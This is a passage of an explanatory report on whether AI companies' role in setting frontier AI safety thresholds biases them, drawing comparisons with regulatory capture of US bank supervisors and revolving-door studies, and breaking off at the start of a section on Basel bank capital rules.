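# Does giving priority to industry practitioners bias where frontier AI safety thresholds are set?

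## What AI safety thresholds are and what it would mean for one to be biased

An AI safety threshold is a point, set in advance, at which the developer of a powerful AI model must tighten security, restrict what users can do with the model, delay its release, or stop building it. These thresholds apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They address large-scale harms, such as a terrorist group making a biological weapon with a model's help, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or a model acting outside human control.

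AI companies set most of these thresholds themselves and publish them in safety frameworks, which are policies on how a developer will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risk from its models. The first framework appeared in September 2023, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most such risk management as voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law.

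So most of the people who set the thresholds work for firms that strict thresholds put at a disadvantage. They also know the models best. Banking, workplace safety and medicine have all faced the question of whether experts' stake in the outcome biases their judgment. That question is hard to answer without first being clear about what a threshold contains.

### Compute, capability and risk

The simplest kind of threshold is a compute threshold, which is based on how much computation was used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Its provider must then test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls training compute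 a very imperfect proxy for danger, but one that a developer can measure easily and forecast early. It recommends using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data or a better design can make a model more capable with no extra compute, so a fixed threshold misses more of the capable models it was meant to catch as methods improve.

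A capability threshold is defined by something dangerous that a model can do. One of Anthropic's, in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and then use, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. To check whether a model has reached such a threshold, testers can ask novices to work through a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, and compare how often they succeed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test of this kind. The result measures danger more directly than a count of operations, but it doesn't account for how many people want such a weapon, whether they can get access to the model, or how good society's defences are.

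A risk threshold is a limit expressed directly as a probability and a severity of harm. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not be more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. AI companies did not appear to have any clear limit of this kind when Koessler and colleagues wrote. The reason is that there is little record of past accidents from which to estimate the odds. Koessler and colleagues advised companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is too much, then map how a model's abilities could lead to the harm, and then set the capability threshold at the ability where the estimated risk passes the limit.

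Different groups set these thresholds. Company staff write the capability thresholds, and at OpenAI an internal safety advisory group reviews and approves the descriptions of possible harm on which they are based. A board of directors may be able to veto a model's release once it crosses a threshold. Legislators have mostly set thresholds for compute. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the high compute figure common in US bills to an executive order by President Biden, and contrasts it with the lower figure in Europe, where officials can also designate smaller models. Standards bodies such as ISO publish general procedures for deciding what risk is acceptable, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that most AI-specific standards predate frontier AI.

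### A judgement of fact and a judgement of value

Setting any safety threshold requires a factual judgement about how likely harm is if a model has a given capability, and a value judgement about how much risk is acceptable and for whom.

Industry insiders have a real advantage in knowing the facts. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally guessed higher, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, observed that "most" leaves room for the very strongest models to have used more. Still, a legislator who relied on the public guesses would have misjudged which models a 10²⁶ threshold covers. Less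 than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had released figures on how well thirteen of its models predict unseen material from the company's own code. Within two days Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, had independently worked out that the error had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, but they could not do this until OpenAI published the figures.

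The advantage has limits even on matters of fact. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, but governments, as Koessler and colleagues point out, hold the intelligence on how many malicious actors there are, what they can do and where society is vulnerable. A chemist at an AI company may know exactly how good a model's advice on nerve agents is but have no better idea than anyone else how many groups would act on it.

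Industry insiders have no special authority on the value question of how much risk is acceptable. Safety regulators in other fields accept very different levels. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability they will accept ranges from one in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. The different activities may explain some of that hundred-thousandfold gap, but hardly all of it. Whoever picks a number has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and whether to err towards needless caution or towards missed danger. Skill in training neural networks does not qualify anyone to make these decisions for the people who would be hurt, which is one reason Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to define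 risk thresholds.

A precise threshold can obscure the judgement used to set it. In October 2026, a confidential draft of Anthropic's proposals to Congress reached the press. The draft would have allowed a model to be blocked only if the model threatened over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). No experiment on a model could show that the threshold should be 50 deaths or serious injuries rather than 5 or 500.

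The same is true of the choice of a baseline for marginal risk, even though that choice looks purely technical. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to the baseline. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's measures it against a world without generative AI. Ziosi and colleagues report that other developers use their own previous model or their competitors' models as the baseline.

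The choice of baseline can decide whether a model passes. Suppose, for illustration, that a company will not release a model that raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by more than 0.2 percentage points, and that each new model in the industry adds 0.1 points to the chance left by its predecessors. If the baseline is the latest rival model, every model passes, and ten releases raise the chance by a full point. If the baseline is the 2021 level, the third model fails. Ziosi and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem. Marginal risk is still a reasonable measure where AI worsens an existing danger such as cybercrime, because a new model is not responsible for all of that danger. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer the marginal measure in such cases, but they worry that if the baseline includes the models rivals are expected to release, each company might behave recklessly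 partly because it expects the others to.

### Whose experience gets priority

Practitioner priority means giving more weight to the judgement of people who build or work on a regulated product than to other people's when setting a rule. It can be written into law, as in California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use for catastrophic risk but lets them choose those thresholds. More often it is a habit of asking the people who were directly involved.

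Among industry practitioners, executives usually see the most, and they answer for the company's commercial fortunes as well as its safety. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits, tied partly to perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, and published them anyway. On the same day Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word. This lowers their perplexity per piece, so a naive comparison would make them look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic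 with the company's own curve and three drawbacks of using perplexity as a limit. Senior people at both companies were proposing and disputing a unit of measurement that could affect which company has to stop first. Nothing in the exchange suggests bad faith, and Pachocki had asked for other measurements alongside perplexity.

Safety researchers on staff work more closely with test results and less with sales figures, but the same employer pays them. Former employees no longer depend on the salary, but they may still own shares or have a grievance, and their knowledge goes out of date quickly in this field.

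Outside evaluators are not insiders in the strict sense of current or recent employees, but they can do little without a company's cooperation. When METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, the company answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on evidence that is not public. Anthropic has since announced, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. That would narrow the gap in knowledge, but the evaluators would still depend on the company for access. Companies might also seek out the least demanding evaluator, a danger that Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) calls "evaluator shopping". To prevent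 this, it suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random.

### Why full knowledge does not remove bias

Bias is different from error, and the people who know the most are not necessarily the least biased, as an invented example shows.

Suppose an AI model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm, probability times size, is $100 million. If a $20 million safeguard would remove the danger completely, society should want it, because it would come out $80 million ahead. But suppose the firm would bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people would bear the rest. The firm's expected loss is then $10 million, and it will not spend $20 million to avoid that. The firm and the public reach different conclusions even though they agree on every fact and neither is ignorant or lying.

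The same numbers give a threshold for society and one for the firm. If *p* is the probability of harm, *H* its size, *C* the cost of the safeguard and *s* the share of the harm that falls on the firm, then society gains from the safeguard when *pH* is greater than *C*, and the firm gains only when *spH* is greater than *C*. So society's threshold is *p* = *C*/*H*, or 1 in 5,000, and the firm's is *p* = *C*/(*sH*), or 1 in 500. The firm therefore tolerates ten times the risk. Raising *s*, for instance through stricter liability, would narrow this gap, but better research into *p* would not.

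At the original odds, the firm's and society's interests conflict only over safeguards that cost between $10 million and $100 million. The firm would buy a cheaper one without being required to, and society would not want a more expensive one. The calculation also assumes that the firm cares only about money, though many people who work at firms care about other things too.

A threshold is biased when it is systematically higher or lower than it would be if the people setting it had the same evidence but gave full weight to its effects on everyone. Bias can affect where the threshold is set or how risk is measured against it. Fixing a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable, but it also gives the company a stronger reason to find a low risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that the subjectivity of risk estimates leaves room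 for this. They suggest bringing in outside assessors, or asking different assessors to judge different steps of an attack, so that no single person can control the overall estimate.

### Telling bias from correction

Nobody can observe where an unbiased threshold would have been. What the record does offer is changes to thresholds, and five questions can be put to any of them, in a bank's capital rules as much as in an AI company's policy:

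- Which way did the line move?
- Did the change save the industry money?
- Can outsiders check the reason given for it?
- Does an independent estimate of the risk exist?
- Have insiders also moved lines against their own interest?

No single answer settles whether a threshold is biased, and even the direction in which its number moves can mislead. American rules for rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast), or 90 in a million in total. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The stated limit more than tripled, but the total risk allowed hardly changed.

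The money a firm saves from a looser threshold is also poor evidence of bias by itself, because a justified loosening saves as much as an unjustified one. In the invented example, if better evidence cuts the estimated chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the expected harm falls to $10 million and the $20 million safeguard is no longer worth its price to anyone. A firm that drops the safeguard then saves $20 million, the same amount it would have saved by dropping it for a bad reason.

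There is reason to expect some honest loosening of this kind in AI. Companies have tended to set capability thresholds by asking whether a capability could lead to catastrophe, and less often how likely that was. Koessler and colleagues argue that this can make the thresholds too strict, because attackers may never get access to the model and society may strengthen its defences in the meantime. A threshold set early, with little evidence, should change as people learn more. Telling honest loosening from bias therefore depends mostly on the checkable reason and the independent estimate, which are hardest to get when the company holds the evidence.

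Proposals that seem to go against a company's interest also need scrutiny. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that US law cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure it had called a starting point when it supported Senate Bill 53. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently, though he conceded that it cannot see their data. But David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that a 10²⁵ threshold could raise costs for smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an advantage, as reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

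The June proposal partly addresses that objection because it would bind only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Start-ups would be exempt. This is some evidence against bias, but it is weaker than it first appears because a mid-sized rival just over either figure would have the same duties as Anthropic and a much smaller budget.

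## Bank supervisors before and after the 2008 crisis

In the two decades before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the agencies that supervise American banks repeatedly gave the banks what they asked for. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), which is the central bank and also a bank supervisor, let banks expand into the securities business. All four federal banking agencies reduced the capital that banks had to hold against packaged loans. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, blocked states from applying their lending laws to those banks. Many such decisions contributed to the crisis.

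Supervisors might have acted this way because they stood to gain from the banks, or because they had come to see finance as bankers did. Conflict-of-interest rules can limit the influence of personal gain but do much less about a shared outlook, which could also affect officials and evaluators who learn about frontier AI mainly from the people who build it.

### Capture by material interest

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. His argument depends on the costs and benefits falling unevenly. Stigler estimated that quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. That was roughly $25 a person, too little for most voters to look into the quotas or change their vote because of them. The quotas were worth a great deal to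 the oil industry, which therefore had a strong reason to work against any politician who opposed them. In Stigler's theory, an industry gets this kind of favour from a political party in return for votes and resources such as campaign money.

Stigler's examples include a threshold, the limit on truck size and weight that every American state had set by the early 1930s. Limits protected roads from damage by heavy trucks, but the railways also wanted them low because they were losing freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, and so did not compete with the railway, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more. Stigler compared 48 states and found that limits on four-wheeled trucks were higher where more roads had a good surface, where farmers had more trucks, and where the average rail journey was longer, which meant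 that railways had less to fear from trucks. Together these factors accounted for about half the variation between states. The limits reflected the state of the roads and the interests of both farmers and railways, and nobody could have separated these influences by looking at one state's limit.

Stigler also tested whether larger and more urban occupations won licensing laws earlier. More than half of those estimates were statistically insignificant, and Stigler conceded that the results were not robust.

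Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", but it became the standard reference for the idea. The article's weak point is Stigler's view that researchers should infer what a law was intended to do from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, repeat the economist Roger Noll's objection that any regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

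The industries Stigler studied, such as airlines and licensed trades, benefited from rules that kept rivals out, whereas banks before 2008 mostly wanted fewer and weaker rules. Carpenter and Moss call the weakening of rules in an industry's favour "corrosive capture". Either kind of capture could affect AI thresholds. David Sacks alleged the kind Stigler described when he complained that a lower compute threshold would burden Anthropic's smaller rivals. A company that loosens its own capability thresholds could be accused of corrosive capture.

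### From interest to outlook

The idea that officials might come to think like the industry they regulate is much older than Stigler's article. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He expected that the older the commission got, the more it would "take the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss note that the letter, which scholars have often quoted as proof of capture, contains only a prediction by someone who may have had an interest in the matter.

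Willem Buiter, a former Bank of England policymaker, presented a version of the idea at the Fed's annual conference at Jackson Hole in August 2008. "The Fed listens to Wall Street and believes what it hears," he said, according to a Bloomberg report reposted in Jesse's Crossroads Cafe's *The Fed's Fatal Attraction with Wall Street* (2008). He called this "cognitive regulatory capture", in which officials absorb an industry's aims and "perception of reality" "as if by osmosis", without anyone having to offer them anything. The economist Alan Blinder, the assigned respondent, defended the Fed just as forthrightly, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Deep questions from Jackson Hole* (2008). Buiter was partly explaining how the Fed had reacted to the panic of 2007 and 2008. In a panic, a central bank has to ask traders which markets have stopped working, so its listening to them is weak evidence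 that it believed them too much.

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak tried to explain how regulators might absorb the views of the industry they oversee. He argued that officials are more likely to accept a view from people they regard as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know.

Group identity affects judgement even when the groups mean little. In one experiment, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although they had been assigned to platoons at random. Kwak's regulatory example is a 1992 lawsuit in which Barbara Smiley, a Californian, alleged that Citibank's credit-card late fees broke Californian law. During the lawsuit, the OCC proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. This mattered because federal law let a bank follow the interest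 rules of the state where its card business was located, and Citibank had chosen South Dakota. Twenty-five states supported Smiley, while fifteen states, the bankers' association and the OCC supported Citibank. The Supreme Court deferred to the OCC.

Kwak suggests that an official who sees herself as a steward of efficient markets will readily accept that a single set of fee rules makes credit cheaper, while one who sees herself as a defender of the "little guy" will be harder to convince, even if both want ordinary people to be better off. Before 2010 no federal agency had consumer protection as its main task, so people rarely became bank regulators to protect consumers. When staff of the new consumer agency first visited one large bank that year, an executive mistook an official from the bank's usual regulator for one of them. "No, I'm one of you," the official replied. Kwak accepts, though,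 that the OCC may have reached its view of late fees simply by interpreting the statute.

Kwak illustrates the effect of status with an experiment in which players offered more money to "stars" of a trivia quiz, although the experimenters had in effect picked the stars at random. Bankers had wealth and glamour, and at the peak, finance took 40 percent of the Princeton seniors who went straight into work. They also had academic prestige, which Kwak illustrates with the decision to let banks use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed. Officials who might not understand the mathematics had to choose between an old formula and a new method. Everyone knew the old formula was wrong, because it treated all mortgages as half as risky as all commercial loans. Famous economists supported the new method, but nobody had tested it in practice. Kwak worries that the prestige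 of modern finance gave officials a reason to prefer the new method whether or not it was better, although it is often sensible to defer to experts on a technical question.

Relationships matter because people care what their regular contacts think of them. One study found that supermarket cashiers' speed depended on the productivity of the colleagues behind them, but only if they often worked the same shifts. After a friendly meeting at the Treasury, where the only material benefit was cookies, the financial blogger Steve Randy Waldman felt more sympathetic to the officials and, in his words, "corrupted, a little".

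Kwak's regulatory example is the writing of detailed rules after the crisis. A coalition of hundreds of progressive groups had taken part in the debate in Congress, but it could not keep up once the work moved to the agencies. Early in 2011 Gary Gensler, who chaired the agency that regulates derivatives, counted 475 meetings in five months and estimated that over 90 percent were with large institutions or corporations. The figure measures access, but it doesn't show whether the meetings changed any official's mind.

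Frontier AI closely fits the conditions under which Kwak expects cultural capture to be strongest: the issues are technically complex, the industry has high status, and officials and industry staff know each other socially.

### Sincere belief or capture

An obvious alternative to Kwak's theory of cultural capture is that officials believed in free markets for ordinary intellectual reasons. Academic finance seemed to support deregulation, think tanks promoted it, and presidents from Ronald Reagan onwards could appoint people who already agreed with it. Kwak grants all this. The case for deregulation was plausible at the time, and a bad outcome does not prove that a decision was bad. Kwak concludes that in most cases it will be impossible to prove that cultural capture was decisive.

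Officials did hear opposing views. In 2003 the OCC received more than 2,700 comments on two proposed rules that would override state laws. Excluding form letters, the vast majority opposed the rules, but the OCC kept the central provisions. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, a leading finance scholar, warned the Fed's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. Senior figures there strongly criticised Rajan, and Fed policy did not change. Cultural capture would explain why officials dismissed these warnings, but so would a sincere belief in markets.

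More direct evidence came from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, describes emails from its investigation of Goldman Sachs over a mortgage investment called ABACUS. The head of the SEC team that investigated complex mortgage securities wrote about "good people who have done one bad thing". James Kidney, an SEC lawyer who wanted to pursue Goldman's senior executives, had warned colleagues not to adopt the thinking of the people who sponsored such deals. Written evidence of an official's sympathy for defendants is rare, but the emails do not show whether that sympathy decided the case. Kwak acknowledges that the SEC might have lost the broader action Kidney wanted.

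Wilmarth (2013), in *Turning a Blind Eye*, gives four reasons for Wall Street's influence in Washington:

- spending on lobbying and election campaigns;
- competition between regulators to attract large banks;
- the political and career costs to officials who resist;
- cognitive capture.

By mid-2013, regulators had missed the deadlines for more than 60 percent of the rules Congress required after the crisis. The first three pressures could explain that delay without the fourth, so the delay is poor evidence for the fourth.

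Carpenter and Moss ask for much stricter proof of capture than most accusers offer. They compare the usual standard to convicting a son of his father's murder because the two had argued a few days earlier. They define capture as the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should therefore give a refutable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately acted to cause an appreciable part of that shift.

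The late-fee case fails this test at the first step, because cheaper credit can reasonably be seen as in the public interest. The Office of Thrift Supervision departed more clearly from the public interest when it let IndyMac, a mortgage lender, backdate new capital to look sounder than it was. But the agency was funded by fees from the firms it supervised and seemed to attract them with promises of lax regulation, so Stigler's theory explains its behaviour without reference to culture.

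Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard to cultural capture, counting a change in the intellectual climate only if it harmed the public and came from firms' deliberate efforts. That standard is fair for accusing an industry but too narrow for judging a threshold. If officials underestimate a risk because they have absorbed bankers' view of it, the resulting limit is too lax whether or not any banker planned it.

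Their distinction between strong and weak capture is more useful for that purpose. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped or replaced the regulation. Under weak capture, industry influence makes the regulation less valuable, but it is still better than nothing. Suppose a rule costs $20 million and would prevent $100 million of harm, a net gain of $80 million. If lobbying weakens it so that it prevents only $60 million, the net gain falls to $40 million, and capture is weak. If it prevents only $10 million, the rule causes a net loss of $10 million, and capture is strong. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common and that critics are too quick to assume the strong kind.

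### Inside the New York Fed

The fullest inside account of how supervisors treated banks comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a Columbia Business School professor and former investment banker, to find out why the New York Fed had not seen the crisis coming. Beim worked through the summer with eight of the New York Fed's senior vice presidents. They expected the report to stay confidential, which made it easier to be candid, but the official commission on the crisis obtained it and put it online.

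They found that supervisors had "paid excessive deference to banks", which made them less aggressive in finding problems and following them up. Staff were afraid to speak up, and ideas got "vetted to death". An account by the news organisation ProPublica, excerpted in Muckraker Farm's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), describes layers of review that watered down examiners' findings. Officials at the New York Fed asked Beim to remove the phrase "regulatory capture", according to ICBA's *Regulatory Capture Old News for Community Banks* (2014). ICBA is a trade group for small banks, which had their own complaint that regulators treated the largest banks too gently.

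Beim's conclusion was more limited than the headlines. In *Testimony of David O. Beim*, Beim (2014) told a Senate subcommittee that the 2009 review had found a pattern of timidity but no evidence that the New York Fed put banks' interests ahead of the public's. He called this timidity a "weak form" of capture, by which he meant lax enforcement of rules that firms dislike. Carpenter and Moss use "weak" differently.

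Beim attributed the timidity to supervisors' hopes of better-paid jobs at banks and to their need for bankers to explain things to them. In about 1980, when Beim ran investment banking at Bankers Trust, the New York Fed asked to send a team to learn about swaps, then a new kind of financial contract. Beim taught the visitors for several hours, but they left with only an elementary understanding. Beim argued that supervisors can demand data but have to talk to the people involved to learn what the data mean, and that confrontational supervisors will get little beyond the facts. Outside evaluators of AI models face much the same difficulty when they rely on a company's staff to interpret its test results.

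In a 1997 study for the New York Fed, Beim had advised it to spend more time understanding banks' businesses and to monitor them continuously instead of in a single year-end examination (Common Dreams, 2014, republishing an article by ProPublica). Regular contact lets supervisors learn what a bank is doing, but it also leads them to form the relationships that Kwak worries about.

In September 2014, ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on secret recordings made by Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed had assigned to Goldman Sachs and later dismissed. On the recordings, Mike Silva, who led the supervision of Goldman, tells colleagues that he will press the bank hard, but when the moment comes he behaves very timidly, in Beim's description. Segarra had offered to accept being overruled as long as she could submit her findings. Silva knew about the problem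 because he was one of the eight officials who had worked on Beim's report, and Beim considered him bright and conscientious. In 2013 he left for GE Capital, a large finance company. Beim suggested that the possibility of such a job must have been at the back of Silva's mind, but that is a guess about motive. The recordings are direct evidence of deference, though they come from one examiner at one bank, and she chose what to record.

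Some supervisors kept quiet for reasons that had little to do with banks. Beim's group also found officers "intensely deferential to their superiors". The Fed's inspector general found that staff who supervise large banks held back their views for reasons that included fear of retaliation in performance reviews and a belief that speaking up would achieve nothing (Federal Reserve OIG, 2016). An examiner who keeps quiet to please a manager may have no sympathy for the bank. The bank benefits either way, but more independent-minded staff would fix only part of the problem if managers could still suppress their findings.

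### What practitioners think

People who work in finance mostly reject the charge of capture. In 2015, consultants interviewed 73 senior people in North America, Britain and Asia for *Corrupt or Collaborative* (2016), a study by the CFA Institute, a professional association of investment managers and analysts. Most did not regard capture as a persistent or harmful problem, and only one believed that the industry could capture its regulators. None could fully describe a case in which someone from the industry had set out to corrupt the regulatory process, but several named outcomes they considered capture, such as delays to the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit.

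These answers deserve some weight because the interviewees had direct experience of regulation and spoke under a promise of anonymity. But 51 of the 73 worked in the industry, and many had worked in both industry and regulation. If Kwak is right, people who share an industry's outlook would not recognize it as a bias. CFA Institute itself raised the possibility that the interviewees were protecting their own interests, and judged that the truth lay between their view and the public's.

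Their answers to narrower questions fit Kwak's theory better. Participants in every region overwhelmingly chose relationships over seniority or friendships as the most useful way to influence regulators, although most of the regulators did not answer. They also agreed that investors have too little voice in nearly all markets, an imbalance that can arise without corruption.

### Silicon Valley Bank

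Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, collapsed in March 2023 when depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The following month, Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published a *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*. Barr blamed the bank's managers first, but he also found that supervisors had failed to appreciate how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. When they did find problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough, the same failure Beim had described fourteen years earlier. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers.

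Barr, unlike Buiter, put part of the blame on a deliberate change of policy after 2018, when the Fed loosened its requirements for banks of this size and encouraged a less assertive style of supervision. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. Congress and senior officials chose this policy, and examiners who disagreed would still have had to follow it. Barr had arrived only in 2022, so he also had a reason to stress his predecessors' decisions.

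In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, urged the Senate to raise the size at which banks faced stricter federal standards, arguing that banks like his did not pose a systemic risk. In 2018 Congress raised the automatic threshold from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, but left the Fed some discretion over banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had a little over $200 billion at the end of 2022. When it failed, the government invoked an exception for systemic risk to protect its uninsured depositors.

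The threshold moved in the industry's favour, the change saved banks money, and the reason Becker gave for it turned out to be wrong about his own bank. That is a good reason to distrust similar assurances, but it does not show that a $250 billion threshold was wrong for every bank. Many members of Congress also supported the change for their own reasons.

### What happens when regulators change jobs

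Records of moves between regulators and industry can help to separate capture from expertise. Such moves are common. In competition law, Jan Broulík, writing for ProMarket, traced the next jobs of 73 officials who left one bureau of the US Federal Trade Commission between 2014 and early 2020, and found that 52 had gone into private practice. That figure does not measure how they had behaved in office. An official who hopes for a job might go easy on a future employer, or might be tougher if employers prefer people with a record of skilled, demanding work.

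Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The revolving door and worker flows in banking regulation*, tracked the careers of federal and state bank regulators using a large collection of public CVs. More people moved both into and out of regulation when enforcement was intense. If banks had been rewarding leniency with jobs, departures should have risen when enforcement was weak. Lucca and colleagues preferred the explanation that strict enforcement makes knowledge of the rules more valuable to employers. Their data cover only overall flows, so they cannot show whether a particular examiner had spared a particular bank.

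*The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) came closer to measuring individual decisions, following 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Enforcement was tougher when the SEC's lawyer later joined a law firm that defends clients against the SEC, which suggests that the lawyers were demonstrating their skill. There was some evidence that enforcement was weaker when the lawyer later joined a firm based in Washington, D.C. Because these lawyers' future employers were law firms, and not usually the companies they had been suing, they could be hard on a defendant without offending a firm that might hire them.

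Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that financial firms' risk fell after they hired people from their regulators. This fits the idea that the firms were hiring for expertise in managing risk. But the finding is about the recruits' work in their new jobs, and people who managed risk well at a bank could still have been lenient examiners earlier.

Credit ratings allow a more direct test. Rating agencies are private companies that grade how likely a borrower is to repay. More than one agency often grades the same borrower, so a second agency's rating can serve as the independent estimate that most arguments about capture lack. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who left to work for companies they had rated. They compared each analyst's ratings with another agency's ratings of the same company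 and looked at how the gap changed before the analyst left. The analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers but not those of the other companies they covered.

Kempf (*The job rating game*, 2020) found both effects among analysts who rated complex securities. Analysts whom investment banks later hired were more accurate than colleagues rating similar securities at the same time, except when their future employer had underwritten the security. An average can hide this exception. Suppose an ordinary analyst misses the right grade by one step on each of 50 securities. Another analyst misses by 0.8 of a step on 45 of them but rates the other five, which her future employer underwrote, 1.5 steps too generously. Her average error is 0.87 of a step, which is lower than the ordinary analyst's, even though she is less accurate on the five securities where she has a personal interest.

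Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other firms that might have done so. Later patents cited the resulting patents less often, a sign of lower quality, which makes it harder to argue that the examiners had simply recognised better inventions rather than shown favouritism.

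The six studies conflict less than they seem to. Those that support the expertise explanation mostly measure how well people perform in general, or what happens after they change jobs. The clearest signs of capture appear in officials' decisions about the firms that later hire them. None of the studies would detect an official who shared the industry's outlook, treated every firm gently and never changed jobs, the case that worried Buiter and Kwak.

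The harm from the favouritism depends on what share of an official's decisions concern a likely employer. Likely employers were involved in a small share of the securities Kempf's analysts rated. A frontier AI regulator would supervise only a handful of developers, and almost any of them might be an official's next employer.

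## Bank capital rules that let banks measure their own risk

Kwak suspected that the prestige of modern finance helped persuade officials to let large banks calculate their own capital requirements. Prestige can't be measured, but the banks' calculations depend on predictions of how many borrowers will default within a year. Anyone with the right records can check those predictions against the actual number of defaults a year later.

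A bank's capital is mainly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Banks usually prefer borrowed money because it is cheaper, partly for tax reasons and partly because lenders expect governments to rescue large banks. Even a slightly lower capital requirement can be worth billions of dollars to a big bank. The minimum requirement is therefore a safety threshold in which the industry has a large financial stake, and from 2007 the largest banks supplied the most important number used to calculate it.

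### How an estimate becomes a requirement

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets the international minimum for bank capital. When it reached its first agreement, Basel I, in 1988, its members were central bankers and supervisors from about a dozen rich countries. Basel I sorted assets into a few categories and gave each a risk weight, such as zero for government bonds and 100 percent for company loans. A bank multiplied the value of each asset by its weight, added up the results to get its risk-weighted assets, and needed capital equal to at least 8 percent of the total. A €100 loan to any company therefore required at least €8 of capital.

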